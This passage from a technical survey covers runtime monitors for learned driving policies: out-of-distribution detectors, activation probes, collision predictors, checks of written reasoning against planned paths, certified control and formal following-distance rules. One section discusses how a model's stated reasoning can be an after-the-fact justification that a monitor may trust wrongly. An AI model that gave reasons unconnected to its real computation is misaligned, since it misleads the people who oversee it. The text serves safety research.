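Like the collision predictor of Cheng and colleagues, other recent monitors learn from failures, which avoids treating every odd image as a danger. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor trained on a fixed set of drives may still be unreliable for behaviour that is rare in that set. They address this by using the current monitor to choose new scenarios to simulate, adding the results to the training data, and repeating the process. Other methods use uncertainty estimates or probes of the policy's activations to check for signs of failure inside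 the policy.

### What a detector can learn from normal data

Researchers have also studied whether any method could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from normal ones alone. Experiments suggest that no current method recognises every kind. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared monitors on a network that reads handwritten digits. GradNorm was the best of those tested at detecting images with added noise, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89. But it scored 0 on images with inverted colours, which means that it rated them as more normal than the real ones. MDS scored 1.00 on the inverted images but 0.62 on the noisy ones.

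Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that better training methods cannot fully solve this problem. They call the problem learnable if a single training procedure, given more and more normal examples, gets as close as desired to the best detector of its type for every combination of normal and unfamiliar data under consideration. Their first result is that the problem is not learnable when all combinations are allowed.

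The difficulty comes from overlap. Suppose a training set contains some damp roads, while the rainy days that the engineers left out also include moments that look just like a damp road. If rainy days are rare, the best detector accepts damp roads, because most of them are normal. If rainy days are common, the best detector rejects them. The training set contains no rainy days and so gives no hint of how common they are. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that any learnable case must meet:

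lowest combined error = (1 − α) × lowest error on normal inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on normal inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But with overlap, no single detector can do both, and the left-hand side is above zero.

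The second result concerns cases without overlap, where every input is clearly normal or unfamiliar. Detection still isn't learnable in general if the detectors have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many inputs. Limited complexity normally makes ordinary classification learnable, because the training set includes examples of every class. Here the unfamiliar inputs could lie in any gap between the normal ones, and the normal examples don't show which.

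For a common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible images is so large that this is of little practical help. For images of 66 by 200 pixels, the size that Stocco and Calzana's steering networks used, the number is about 95,000 digits long.

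These theorems do not rule out a useful monitor for a car with a limited operating area. They concern detectors that must work across a wide range of possible conditions, and an operator that runs one fleet in one city by day faces far fewer. Fang and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible distributions of normal inputs, detection is learnable if and only if one detector can be nearly ideal for the normal inputs and all the unfamiliar ones at once. They expect this to work for images that differ clearly in both content and style, such as a view through a blocked lens compared with an ordinary street. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the problems proved impossible become learnable if the amount of training data can vary from case to case, rather than one amount having to be enough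 for all.

Restricting the car to a limited area narrows the range of normal inputs but doesn't rule out abnormal ones, such as objects that can fall off a lorry. Engineers also need training data that matches the area, which is hard to get. When Dario and colleagues checked a public dataset of runway images against a written operational design domain, only 64% of the training images fell inside it. The theorems concern the recognition of unfamiliar inputs, so even a monitor that met all the conditions would miss the policy's mistakes on familiar ones.

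### The case for keeping input monitors

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* has four authors, three of whom later worked with Dario on the runway study, which keeps input monitors as one of three layers. They argue that each layer detects problems that another cannot. In their example, the first layer checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits for landing. An out-of-focus camera doesn't change those readings, so the first layer misses the fault, but an input monitor can detect the blur directly.

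Their input monitor is much simpler than an autoencoder. It measures the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in each image, and rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. To test it, they altered the images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths, to represent bad weather, poor light and camera faults. Because a monitor of this kind never reads the network's activations or output, an alarm indicates a problem with the image rather than with the network's interpretation of it, so a technician knows where to start looking.

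The same reasoning applies to a car with mud on its lens, or one driving into fog that its designers never meant it to handle. Engineers must still decide how much mud or fog should trigger the alarm. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set of images out of distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. With that definition, engineers could find the density of fog at which a driving policy begins to leave its lane, and set the alarm threshold just below that density. They would have to repeat the measurement after each retraining, because the new version may cope with more or less fog than the old one.

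## Can the policy's own signals warn of a coming failure?

An input monitor does little to help when the policy makes a mistake on an ordinary street in clear daylight. The policy's plans, activations or generated text may still show signs of the mistake, and researchers have tried several ways to detect them.

### Disagreement among copies of a policy

A network outputs a path even when its training data give little guidance on what to do. To estimate how well the data support that path, engineers can compare the outputs of several networks given the same input. In a deep ensemble, they train one design several times from different random starting values. The copies tend to agree in situations that the data cover well and diverge in others. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with a single network by running it several times on the same input, each time with a different random selection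 of its internal values switched off. In both methods, the spread of the outputs serves as the risk score.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in real traffic. A frame counted as hazardous if the policy's planned path would come within about a metre of another road user or object in the next three seconds. Roughly 8% of frames were hazardous. The spread of the planned endpoints was a poor predictor of these frames. Dropout gave a ROC-AUC of 0.64 on UniAD with four passes and 0.67 with ten. An ensemble of five gave 0.60 on UniAD and 0.63 on VAD.

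One likely reason is that the spread measures uncertainty about where the car will be, not danger. At an empty junction, one copy may plan to set off a second earlier than another, which puts their endpoints metres apart even though both paths are safe. The copies can also all plan nearly the same path into a collision, because they learn from the same recordings. If those recordings contain few pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, every copy may plan to continue at 40 km/h when one does.

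The five copies in this test had even more in common, because Xiong and colleagues retrained only the later parts of each policy and used one perception system for all five. If that system missed a pedestrian, so did every copy. Disagreement among completely separate networks might be more useful, but the car would have to run several full policies at once.

Xiong and colleagues got a better warning signal from the same ensemble by checking whether each copy's path would hit any road user at the position that copy predicted. They used the share of copies with a predicted collision as the score, which raised the ROC-AUC to 0.82 on UniAD and 0.70 on VAD. Most of the improvement on UniAD came from the collision check, since the same check on a single copy already reached about 0.79.

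### Plans that change from moment to moment

A policy replans several times a second, and each plan covers several seconds, so consecutive plans overlap for most of their length. If one plan passes a parked van and the next, made a tenth of a second later, stops behind it although nothing on the street has changed, the policy is probably having trouble. A monitor can measure such jumps without access to the network's internals or examples of past crashes.

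*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a monitor built on this idea for robots that move around and handle objects. The robots use diffusion policies, which produce an action by sampling from a range of plausible ones. Such a policy might reach around an obstacle on the left in one sample and on the right in the next, without either being a mistake. Sentinel therefore uses a statistical measure of consistency over time, which detects erratic behaviour quickly and with negligible computation.

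A robot can also fail while acting consistently, by confidently repeating actions that don't accomplish the task. A consistency check doesn't detect these failures, so Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to judge whether the robot is making progress. The two detectors together caught 18% more failures than either did alone.

Dividing the work this way suits a robot arm better than a car. Agia and colleagues leave only the less urgent failures to the vision-language model, but in traffic a steady failure is often urgent, as with the smooth path past the parked van.

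Jumps between plans still help predict failures when the policy is driving. As a baseline, Liang and colleagues tested a score that summarises recent changes in the planned path and the controls. On Bench2Drive, a set of routes in the CARLA driving simulator, it predicted failures up to two seconds ahead with a ROC-AUC of 0.72 for the policy DriveTransformer, 0.75 for UniAD and 0.81 for VAD. These figures are higher than those for ensemble spread on nuScenes, but the two tests are hard to compare. In Bench2Drive the policy controls the car, and a car that is about to crash may already be swerving, whereas in nuScenes a human is driving and the policy's plans have no effect.

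### The Structured Representation Probe

Liang and colleagues built their own monitor, the Structured Representation Probe, to read activations directly. DriveTransformer, like UniAD and VAD, keeps separate vectors for other road users, the car itself and the map. The probe leaves the policy unchanged and gives each vector *x* a risk score:

ℓ = *w* · *x* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b* separately for each of the three kinds of vector. Before scoring a vector, the probe rescales it using the averages and spreads recorded in training. The formula is deliberately simple. A probe with only 800 to 2,300 adjustable numbers can't interpret the road scene itself, so if it predicts failures, the policy's vectors must already contain the relevant information in an accessible form.

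The probe then has to turn many scores into one. A plain average would hide a single dangerous pedestrian among dozens of harmless vectors, and taking the maximum would let one noisy vector set off the alarm. Liang and colleagues use a compromise called log-mean-exp pooling:

*g* = τ log[(1/*N*) Σ exp(ℓₙ/τ)]

The sum runs over all *N* vectors, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Liang and colleagues set τ to 1. The final risk is *r* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵍ), a number between 0 and 1.

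Suppose 99 vectors score −3 and one scores +5. Log-mean-exp pooling gives a risk of 0.61, while the plain average would give 0.05 and the maximum 0.99. Dividing by *N* keeps a long list of harmless vectors from looking dangerous. Without it, 100 vectors at −3 would add up to a risk of 0.83. The division also somewhat dilutes the signal in busy scenes. If the same dangerous vector were one of 1,000, the risk would fall to 0.17. In practice, the choice of pooling mattered less than this example might suggest. On DriveTransformer, log-mean-exp had a PR-AUC of 0.261 and the plain average 0.251.

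Liang and colleagues labeled the data by letting each policy drive the routes and recording its failures: collisions, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the planned route. Every frame in the two seconds before a failure counts as hazardous. During training, the probe also predicts three types of failure separately (collisions with moving road users, collisions with fixed objects, and broken rules). The alarm does not use these extra predictions, but training the probe to make them improved the alarm. On DriveTransformer, the share of failures with a warning rose from 42% to 50%.

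The labels are somewhat crude. If a pedestrian steps out one second before a collision, the frame from a second earlier is also labeled hazardous, although nothing was wrong at that point. No monitor could have a good reason to flag every such frame.

Liang and colleagues trained the probe on 132 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes, used 44 to choose its settings and tested it on the other 44. The table compares the probe with the baseline that measures changes between plans. Both monitors flag at most 5% of safe frames. The mean lead time counts missed events as zero.

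| Policy | Monitor | ROC-AUC | Hazardous frames flagged | Events with an alarm | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Changes between plans | 0.715 | 14.5% | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 30.0% | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| UniAD | Changes between plans | 0.751 | 17.5% | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 43.9% | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| VAD | Changes between plans | 0.810 | 28.0% | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
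| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 55.9% | 71.3% | 1.23 s |

On DriveTransformer, the probe ranks frames much better than the baseline and flags twice as many hazardous ones, but it catches no more failures than the baseline does. The extra flagged frames must mostly come from failures it already catches. If all failures contribute about the same number of frames, the probe flags about 60% of the frames before the failures it catches, compared with about 29% for the baseline. Its alarms are therefore steadier, which would help a system that waits for several in a row. The probe still misses half of the failures, and the fallback never starts for those. At this threshold, the whole system can't cover more than 50% of failures, however well the fallback works.

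The mean lead of 0.70 seconds counts the half of events that the probe misses as zero. For the failures it catches, the average lead is about 1.4 seconds, slightly more than the 1.2 seconds a car needs to stop from 50 km/h in the earlier braking example. So when the probe does warn, it tends to warn in reasonable time.

Some of the successes are probably luck, because 5% of safe frames may raise an alarm and one stray alarm among the 40 frames of a two-second window counts as a success. Liang and colleagues tested another baseline, which compares the cost of the plan under different predictions of the traffic. On DriveTransformer it ranked frames no better than guessing, with a ROC-AUC of 0.496, yet it raised an alarm before 32% of the failures. On UniAD its ROC-AUC was 0.520, barely better than guessing, and it raised an alarm before 49% of the failures. An event recall of 50% is therefore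 weaker evidence of a useful monitor than it seems.

The test set is also small. Only the first failure on each route counts, so there are at most 44 events, and the difference between 49.7% and 50.5% is less than one event. When Liang and colleagues ran the DriveTransformer probe on 220 new routes, with its threshold fixed in advance, event recall rose to 72%, but 6.4% of safe frames also raised an alarm. On 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark, event recall ranged from 50% for UniAD to 68% for DriveTransformer. The probe works beyond the routes it was trained on, but its event recall on any one set of routes is only a rough estimate.

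Collisions with moving road users develop faster than the other failures, and warnings for them came later. On average, the warning came less far ahead of the failure on routes where the car collided with a moving road user than on routes where the failure involved a fixed obstacle or a broken traffic rule.

### Predicting that a plan will collide

A probe can also learn to assess the policy's plan, which doesn't require examples of crashes, as Xiong and colleagues showed with RiskMonitor. Training a network reduces its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. For policies such as UniAD and VAD, part of the loss penalises planned paths that pass too close to the recorded positions of other road users. RiskMonitor learns to predict whether this penalty is above zero for the current plan. The penalty can be calculated during training because the recordings show what the other road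 users did next, but on the road RiskMonitor has to predict it from the policy's internal vectors.

RiskMonitor has two versions. RiskMonitor-T uses an attention mechanism to relate the vector from which the policy produces its path to the vectors for other road users. RiskMonitor-G also receives the policy's predictions in geometric form, including the predicted distance between the car and each road user at six moments over the next three seconds.

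Xiong and colleagues tested the monitors on nuScenes with four structured policies: UniAD, VAD, GenAD and SparseDrive. RiskMonitor-G had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 0.91 on all four. RiskMonitor-T reached 0.82 on UniAD, where adding the geometry raised average precision by 17 percentage points.

A simple rule that raises an alarm if the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path did surprisingly well in comparison. An earlier version of the paper reported that this rule was hardly better than guessing on UniAD, with a ROC-AUC of 0.54. For the current version, Xiong and colleagues checked the coordinates and timing of each policy's predictions against the true positions, and the rule's average precision was then statistically indistinguishable from RiskMonitor-T's on all four policies. However, the rule finds no overlap in 39% to 55% of the collisions. Lowering its threshold can't catch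 these, whereas a learned score still ranks them, so lowering that score's threshold can catch more of them.

Xiong and colleagues also measured false alarms per minute, which is closer to what a passenger would notice. When RiskMonitor-G is allowed one false alarm every two minutes, it detects 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a plan would collide, depending on the policy. When it is allowed one every 30 seconds, it detects 71% to 84%. Both false-alarm rates would be too high for a car that brakes at each alarm. The validation recordings total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

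Between 11% and 21% of the colliding plans involved something that the policy had not detected. RiskMonitor-G, which reads the policy's own vectors, missed most of these collisions on UniAD. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it flagged 18% of them, compared with 79% of the collisions with detected objects. On VAD and SparseDrive, it flagged collisions with undetected objects about as often as those with detected ones. This is probably because UniAD passes on only the road users that it is tracking, while the monitors for VAD and SparseDrive can read the 100 most confident candidates, some of which are too uncertain to count as detections.

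RiskMonitor also needs at least one tracked road user, so Xiong and colleagues had to exclude the 1,369 of UniAD's 6,019 frames in which it tracked no vehicle. When the monitor runs in the car, it never raises an alarm on a frame with nothing tracked. If UniAD fails to detect the only pedestrian on an otherwise empty street, RiskMonitor will therefore give no warning.

### What the 66.5% measures

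The earlier version of the paper reports that RiskMonitor improves collision avoidance by 66.5% when an alarm triggers the brakes. It was tested in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds a vehicle on a collision course in every scenario. UniAD, with a built-in step that shifts its path away from predicted obstacles, crashed in 68.7% of runs, according to the simulator's developers. With RiskMonitor, it crashed in 23.0%. The 66.5% is therefore the relative fall in the crash rate, and the absolute fall is 45.7 percentage points.

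For the current version, Xiong and colleagues repeated the test with 50 runs of each of 20 scenarios and kept each test scene out of the monitor's training data. After the first alarm, the car brakes to a standstill at up to 6 m/s² and stays there. They also let the simple overlap rule trigger the brakes.

| Other vehicle | UniAD alone | Braking on the overlap rule | Braking on RiskMonitor-T | Braking on RiskMonitor-G |
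|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average crash rate | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The relative fall with RiskMonitor-G is now 62.9%. The overlap rule, which needs no training, achieves about three quarters of that improvement. The learned monitors make the largest difference with oncoming vehicles, where the gap closes fastest and the rule hardly helps, but the car still crashes in about half of those runs.

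The test can't measure how much the braking would disrupt driving in normal traffic. Nearly every scenario calls for braking, so unnecessary stops don't lower the score. RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6% and 20% of the safe plans in the scenes that Xiong and colleagues used to set its thresholds. A car that stopped for good at the first such alarm would stop early in an ordinary trip. Xiong and colleagues describe the braking rule as a proof of concept.

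### What is left for a strict policy

All five policies in these two studies are structured. With a strict policy such as TCP, a probe can't score each pedestrian, and the overlap rule has no predicted paths to check. A strict policy also lacks the geometry that improved RiskMonitor so much.

A strict policy does have a layer of activations from which it computes its path. The closest evidence on whether these activations can warn of a failure comes from probes that read only the corresponding part of a structured policy. When Liang and colleagues trained a probe on only DriveTransformer's vectors for the car itself, it caught 49.5% of the failures with a mean lead of 0.70 seconds, practically the same as the full probe, although its ROC-AUC was lower (0.795 against 0.833). Leaving out only the car's vectors reduced the share of failures caught to 31%. This suggests that much of the warning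 signal is in the part of the policy that forms its plan.

Xiong and colleagues had less success with a small network that reads only the planning vector. It was significantly worse than RiskMonitor-T on three of the four policies. In NeuroNCAP its ROC-AUC was 0.64, with an uncertainty range of 0.41 to 0.79, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the earlier version of their paper, they trained a monitor on UniAD's bird's-eye-view features, a grid of numbers that is not divided into road users. Its ROC-AUC was 0.80, almost the same as RiskMonitor's in that version, so a monitor may not need a separate vector for every object.

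This evidence is inconclusive for a strict policy. In DriveTransformer, the vectors for the car exchange information with those for road users and the map throughout the later layers. UniAD's grid feeds modules that learn to detect and track objects. A policy that learned only from human steering may represent a pedestrian less accessibly, or not at all until the path has to change.

Robotics provides some precedents. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) cites recent monitors for vision-language-action policies, which turn images and instructions into robot arm movements. One monitor probes the policy's activations for signs of task progress. Others look for unusual activations and for inconsistencies between successive batches of actions.

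Engineers could train a similar probe for a strict driving policy from crashes recorded in simulation, because Liang and colleagues' labels don't depend on the policy's internals. They would have to retrain the probe after every policy update, since an update can change what each activation represents. It also makes sense to compare the probe with a monitor that uses only the path, the navigation command and the car's motion, all of which a strict policy provides. In the study by Advani and colleagues, such a monitor beat the probe of VAD's planning vectors.

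### Checking the path against the written reasoning

Some vision-language policies write a sentence about what they plan to do before they produce a path. Yu and colleagues asked whether a monitor could treat that sentence as a specification and raise an alarm when the path doesn't carry it out. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open 10-billion-parameter policy from NVIDIA. It writes a short justification, such as a plan to slow down for a red light, and then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

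The evaluation used 150 pairs of text and path from a simulator that reconstructs real drives, with scenes chosen for variety. A text counted as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense as an argument. Only 100 of the 150 texts met all three conditions. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim about the scene that the images did not support, for example that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane. The texts were reliable more often for keeping the lane (61 of 75) than for changing lanes (16 of 42) or giving way (three of eight). One person labelled most of the pairs, and a second checked ten.

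The path did not match the text in 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable text. Such mismatches are hard to find automatically because the text refers to lanes and the path is a list of coordinates. In one case, the text proposed moving slightly left to avoid a bin, and the car did move from about one metre right of its lane's centre to half a metre left of it. But because the road curved right, the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the coordinates alone seemed to contradict the text.

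Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor. The simplest looks up phrases in a dictionary and compares them with labels calculated from the path. Another gives the text and the coordinates to a language model, which rates how well they match. The third, the lane-aware monitor, also tells the language model how far the car is from the centre of its lane at each moment. This requires a detailed map, so the monitor no longer relies on the policy's signals alone. The table shows how often each monitor flagged a mismatch, and how often the annotators considered the flagged path unsafe. The second column names the models that did the rating.

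| Monitor | Rating model | Mismatches flagged (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase dictionary | None | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
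| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

A mismatch is some indication of danger. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matching ones (3%). The lane-aware monitor flagged all seven of these unsafe mismatched paths with every rating model. One version of SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor, flagged three of the nine unsafe paths overall, and another flagged none. Yu and colleagues note that their adaptation of SelfOracle may work less well than the original and that stronger monitors might have found more.

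But most mismatches are harmless, so most alarms are false. Even the best combination flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, so if that share held on the road, the car would receive about two false alarms a second. When Yu and colleagues waited for two alarms in a row, precision in detecting mismatches with Qwen3.5-4B rose from 58% to 88%, and recall fell from 88% to 60%. Waiting reduced false alarms much more here than in Cheng and colleagues' collision tests. One possible reason is that the policy writes a new text for each plan and the rating model's answers vary, so errors are less likely to persist.

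Speed is a separate obstacle. DeepSeek takes 3.75 seconds to check a plan, and a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres in that time. Jev returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing an answer. It is fast enough to check nearly every plan, but it raises the most false alarms of the four lane-aware versions. All the checks used recorded plans, so no alarm changed how the car drove.

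### When the text and the path are both wrong

A perfect comparison of text and path would still miss some unsafe plans, because an unsafe path can match its text. Two of the nine unsafe paths in the main test did. Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, and the path matched the text in five of them.

The text and the path come from the same network and the same images, so they can agree and both be wrong. If the network has not detected a pedestrian behind a van, it may describe the lane as clear and plan a path straight ahead. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the text is "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle", although a car is approaching in the opposite lane. A path that matched this text would pass the consistency check and risk a head-on collision. The text can also be correct but omit an important detail, as when "Turn right" describes both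 a path that follows the road and one that clips the kerb.

Yu and colleagues avoided much of this problem in their evaluation by removing the unreliable texts by hand, which nobody can do in a car. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths among all 150 pairs came with unreliable text, so the published detection rates leave out almost half of the dangerous cases. The monitor might have flagged some of them, but an alarm based on a false description of the scene would be hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues leave automatic screening of the text to future work.

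### Does the text reflect the computation?

A written reason can describe a manoeuvre well without causing it. Research has found that language models' stated reasoning is sometimes a justification produced after the fact. The most direct test for a driving policy is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Yu and colleagues report that when this test was run on two kinds of policy in a benchmark called VLADriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its driving, while ORION's text had no effect on its path.

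Yu and colleagues also describe weaker evidence from Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the same family. After researchers disturbed its sensor input, the path shifted 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it didn't. This is consistent with the text guiding the path, but larger disturbances could also have changed both independently.

The link between a policy's written reasoning and its driving may depend on how developers train the policy. In another study that Yu and colleagues cite, further training Alpamayo models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, often improved the paths but left the written reasoning the same or worse. A monitor tuned on one version of a policy could therefore become less reliable after an update that improves the car's driving.

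The consistency check can be useful even if the text has no influence on the path, because a mismatch between two outputs of the same network is unusual enough to deserve attention. The meaning of a match, however, depends on whether the text reflects why the policy chose the path. A policy like ORION could output a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian when it is actually slowing for a parked van, and it might then fail to slow for the next pedestrian if there is no van.

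## Can an independent checker judge a planned path without knowing why it was chosen?

An independent checker doesn't need to know why the policy chose a path, so unreliable explanations don't affect it. It uses its own estimate of what is on the street to test only whether the path would hit something or break a rule. If it detects a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, it can reject a path that would hit her without knowing whether the policy overlooked her or misjudged her speed.

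### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it, and *Certified Control* applies the same idea to driving. Its monitor has no perception system and relies on the main driving software to supply a certificate, which is evidence that the proposed action is safe. The monitor blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. A certificate contains the action, a selection of sensor readings and, where necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the driving software can choose which readings to include but can't invent any.

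The purpose is to keep the trusted base small. The trusted base is the part of the system that has to work correctly for the car to be safe. Here it consists of the monitor, the sensors, the low-level controls and the actuators, but not the neural networks that interpret the scene. It needs to be small because formal proof takes so much work. *Certified Control* cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

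*Certified Control* argues that a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, can't have three desirable properties at once: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when the action is dangerous, and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to avoid a collision. A monitor with a full perception system can do better, but it is too complex to verify.

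Falling snow makes it hard for a simple monitor to judge whether a path is clear, because lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. If the monitor brakes when a small share of the reflections are close, snow will stop the car on an empty road, but if it requires a larger share, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that tells snow from solid objects would help, but engineers would have to verify that software too.

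The driving software removes snowflakes from the lidar scan and submits the remaining points as a certificate that its planned action is safe. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the lane's full width and height, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough. If all three conditions hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. A mistake by the snow filter can't make a dangerous action pass. For example, if the filter removes a fallen branch along with the snow, it leaves a gap that is too large, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

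*Certified Control* tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when there was enough clear space behind the confetti, and rejected them when the filter had wrongly removed the cables. The monitor took 32 lines of code, and the software that prepared the certificates took 2,162, including libraries. *Certified Control* also proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

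The proof covers only what the certificate establishes. In an earlier version of *Certified Control*, one setting could rule out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, it could rule out only those at least 90 cm wide, such as a car but not a motorcycle. A lidar certificate also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. If a bug in the driving software produces a bad certificate, the car can stop on a clear road.

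### What an opaque driver can supply

*Certified Control* assumes that engineers can justify the main controller's decisions with a logical argument, and it says that end-to-end learning conflicts with this assumption. A policy like PilotNet outputs only a steering angle. A path planner outputs the proposed action in a more useful form, but it doesn't identify the sensor readings that show the path is clear. A structured policy can also output lanes and detected objects, which could serve as the interpretation in a certificate.

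The assumption may be stricter than the lidar certificate needs. That certificate shows that a stretch of road is empty, whatever the policy's reason for choosing it. A separate program could search the lidar data for evidence that the policy's path is clear. Nobody would have to trust that program, since the monitor would reject a bad certificate. *Certified Control* does not test this arrangement. A camera-only policy such as TCP could use it only if the car also had lidar, because camera pixels do not provide the direct evidence that a lidar reflection gives of empty space between the sensor and the object.

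The earlier version did test certificates on a learned component, the neural network that the driver-assistance system Openpilot uses to find lane lines. The certificate contains the camera image and the proposed lines, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. The monitor caught several errors in recorded drives, but it also rejected certificates when other cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop. Even a simple question about lane markings is harder to settle than whether a space is empty, because markings are a social convention and physical measurements don't determine their meaning.

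A checker also needs assumptions about how other road users may move, because the lidar certificate only describes where objects are now. While a pedestrian is behind a van, the certificate that the lane is empty is valid. If she then steps out 8 metres ahead of a car that needs 12 metres to stop, the next certificate fails too late for the car to stop before reaching her.

### A safe following distance

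Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns such assumptions into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

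For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the speed of the following car, *u* the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* the response time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the following car accelerates at up to *a* during the response time and then brakes at only *b*, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*. The first three terms add up to the following car's stopping distance, and the last term is the distance that the car in front covers before it stops.

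For example, if both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 3, 5 and 8 m/s², the distance is 6.9 + 0.4 + 23.7 − 12.1, or about 19 metres. If the gap is smaller, the situation counts as dangerous, and the following car must brake at *b* or harder after the response time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the car either restores a safe distance or stops. The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the amount of computation small. For two cars approaching head-on, the formula adds the two stopping distances, because both cars are closing the gap. *Slow Down, Move Over*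 (2023) formally verifies the same-direction and head-on rules.

The proof assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than *B*. If that car braked at 10 m/s² in the example above, the following car could hit it at about 18 km/h despite obeying the rule. A higher *B* makes such a collision less likely but requires a larger gap. With no limit on *B*, the following car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the required gap grows to 31 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

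A checker can apply these rules to any path because they refer to distances and speeds, not to how the planner chose the path. But it has to measure those quantities, so it still depends on accurate perception. A proof about the rules also doesn't guarantee that they predict crashes well, and the rules did poorly in Cheng and colleagues' highway test.

### All the places a road user could be

Reachable-set checking uses fewer assumptions about what other people will do. The checker calculates every position each road user could occupy at each moment, given limits on speed, acceleration and steering. It does the same for the car, allowing for errors in measurement and control. If the car's set never overlaps another road user's set at the same moment, no behaviour within the assumed limits can cause a collision.

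But these sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle four metres across after one second, and 12 metres across after three. If she is standing on the pavement 1.5 metres from the lane, her set reaches the lane in less than a second, even if she is only waiting for a bus. A car that avoided every such set would keep stopping on an ordinary shopping street.

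Engineers can shrink the sets of positions that other road users might occupy by assuming that people obey traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates this for a road with a no-passing sign. The usual method calculates all the space another car might occupy, then removes the parts where the car would be breaking a rule. The paper's method calculates the set of legal manoeuvres more precisely, so the resulting region is smaller and the automated car has more room to find a safe path.

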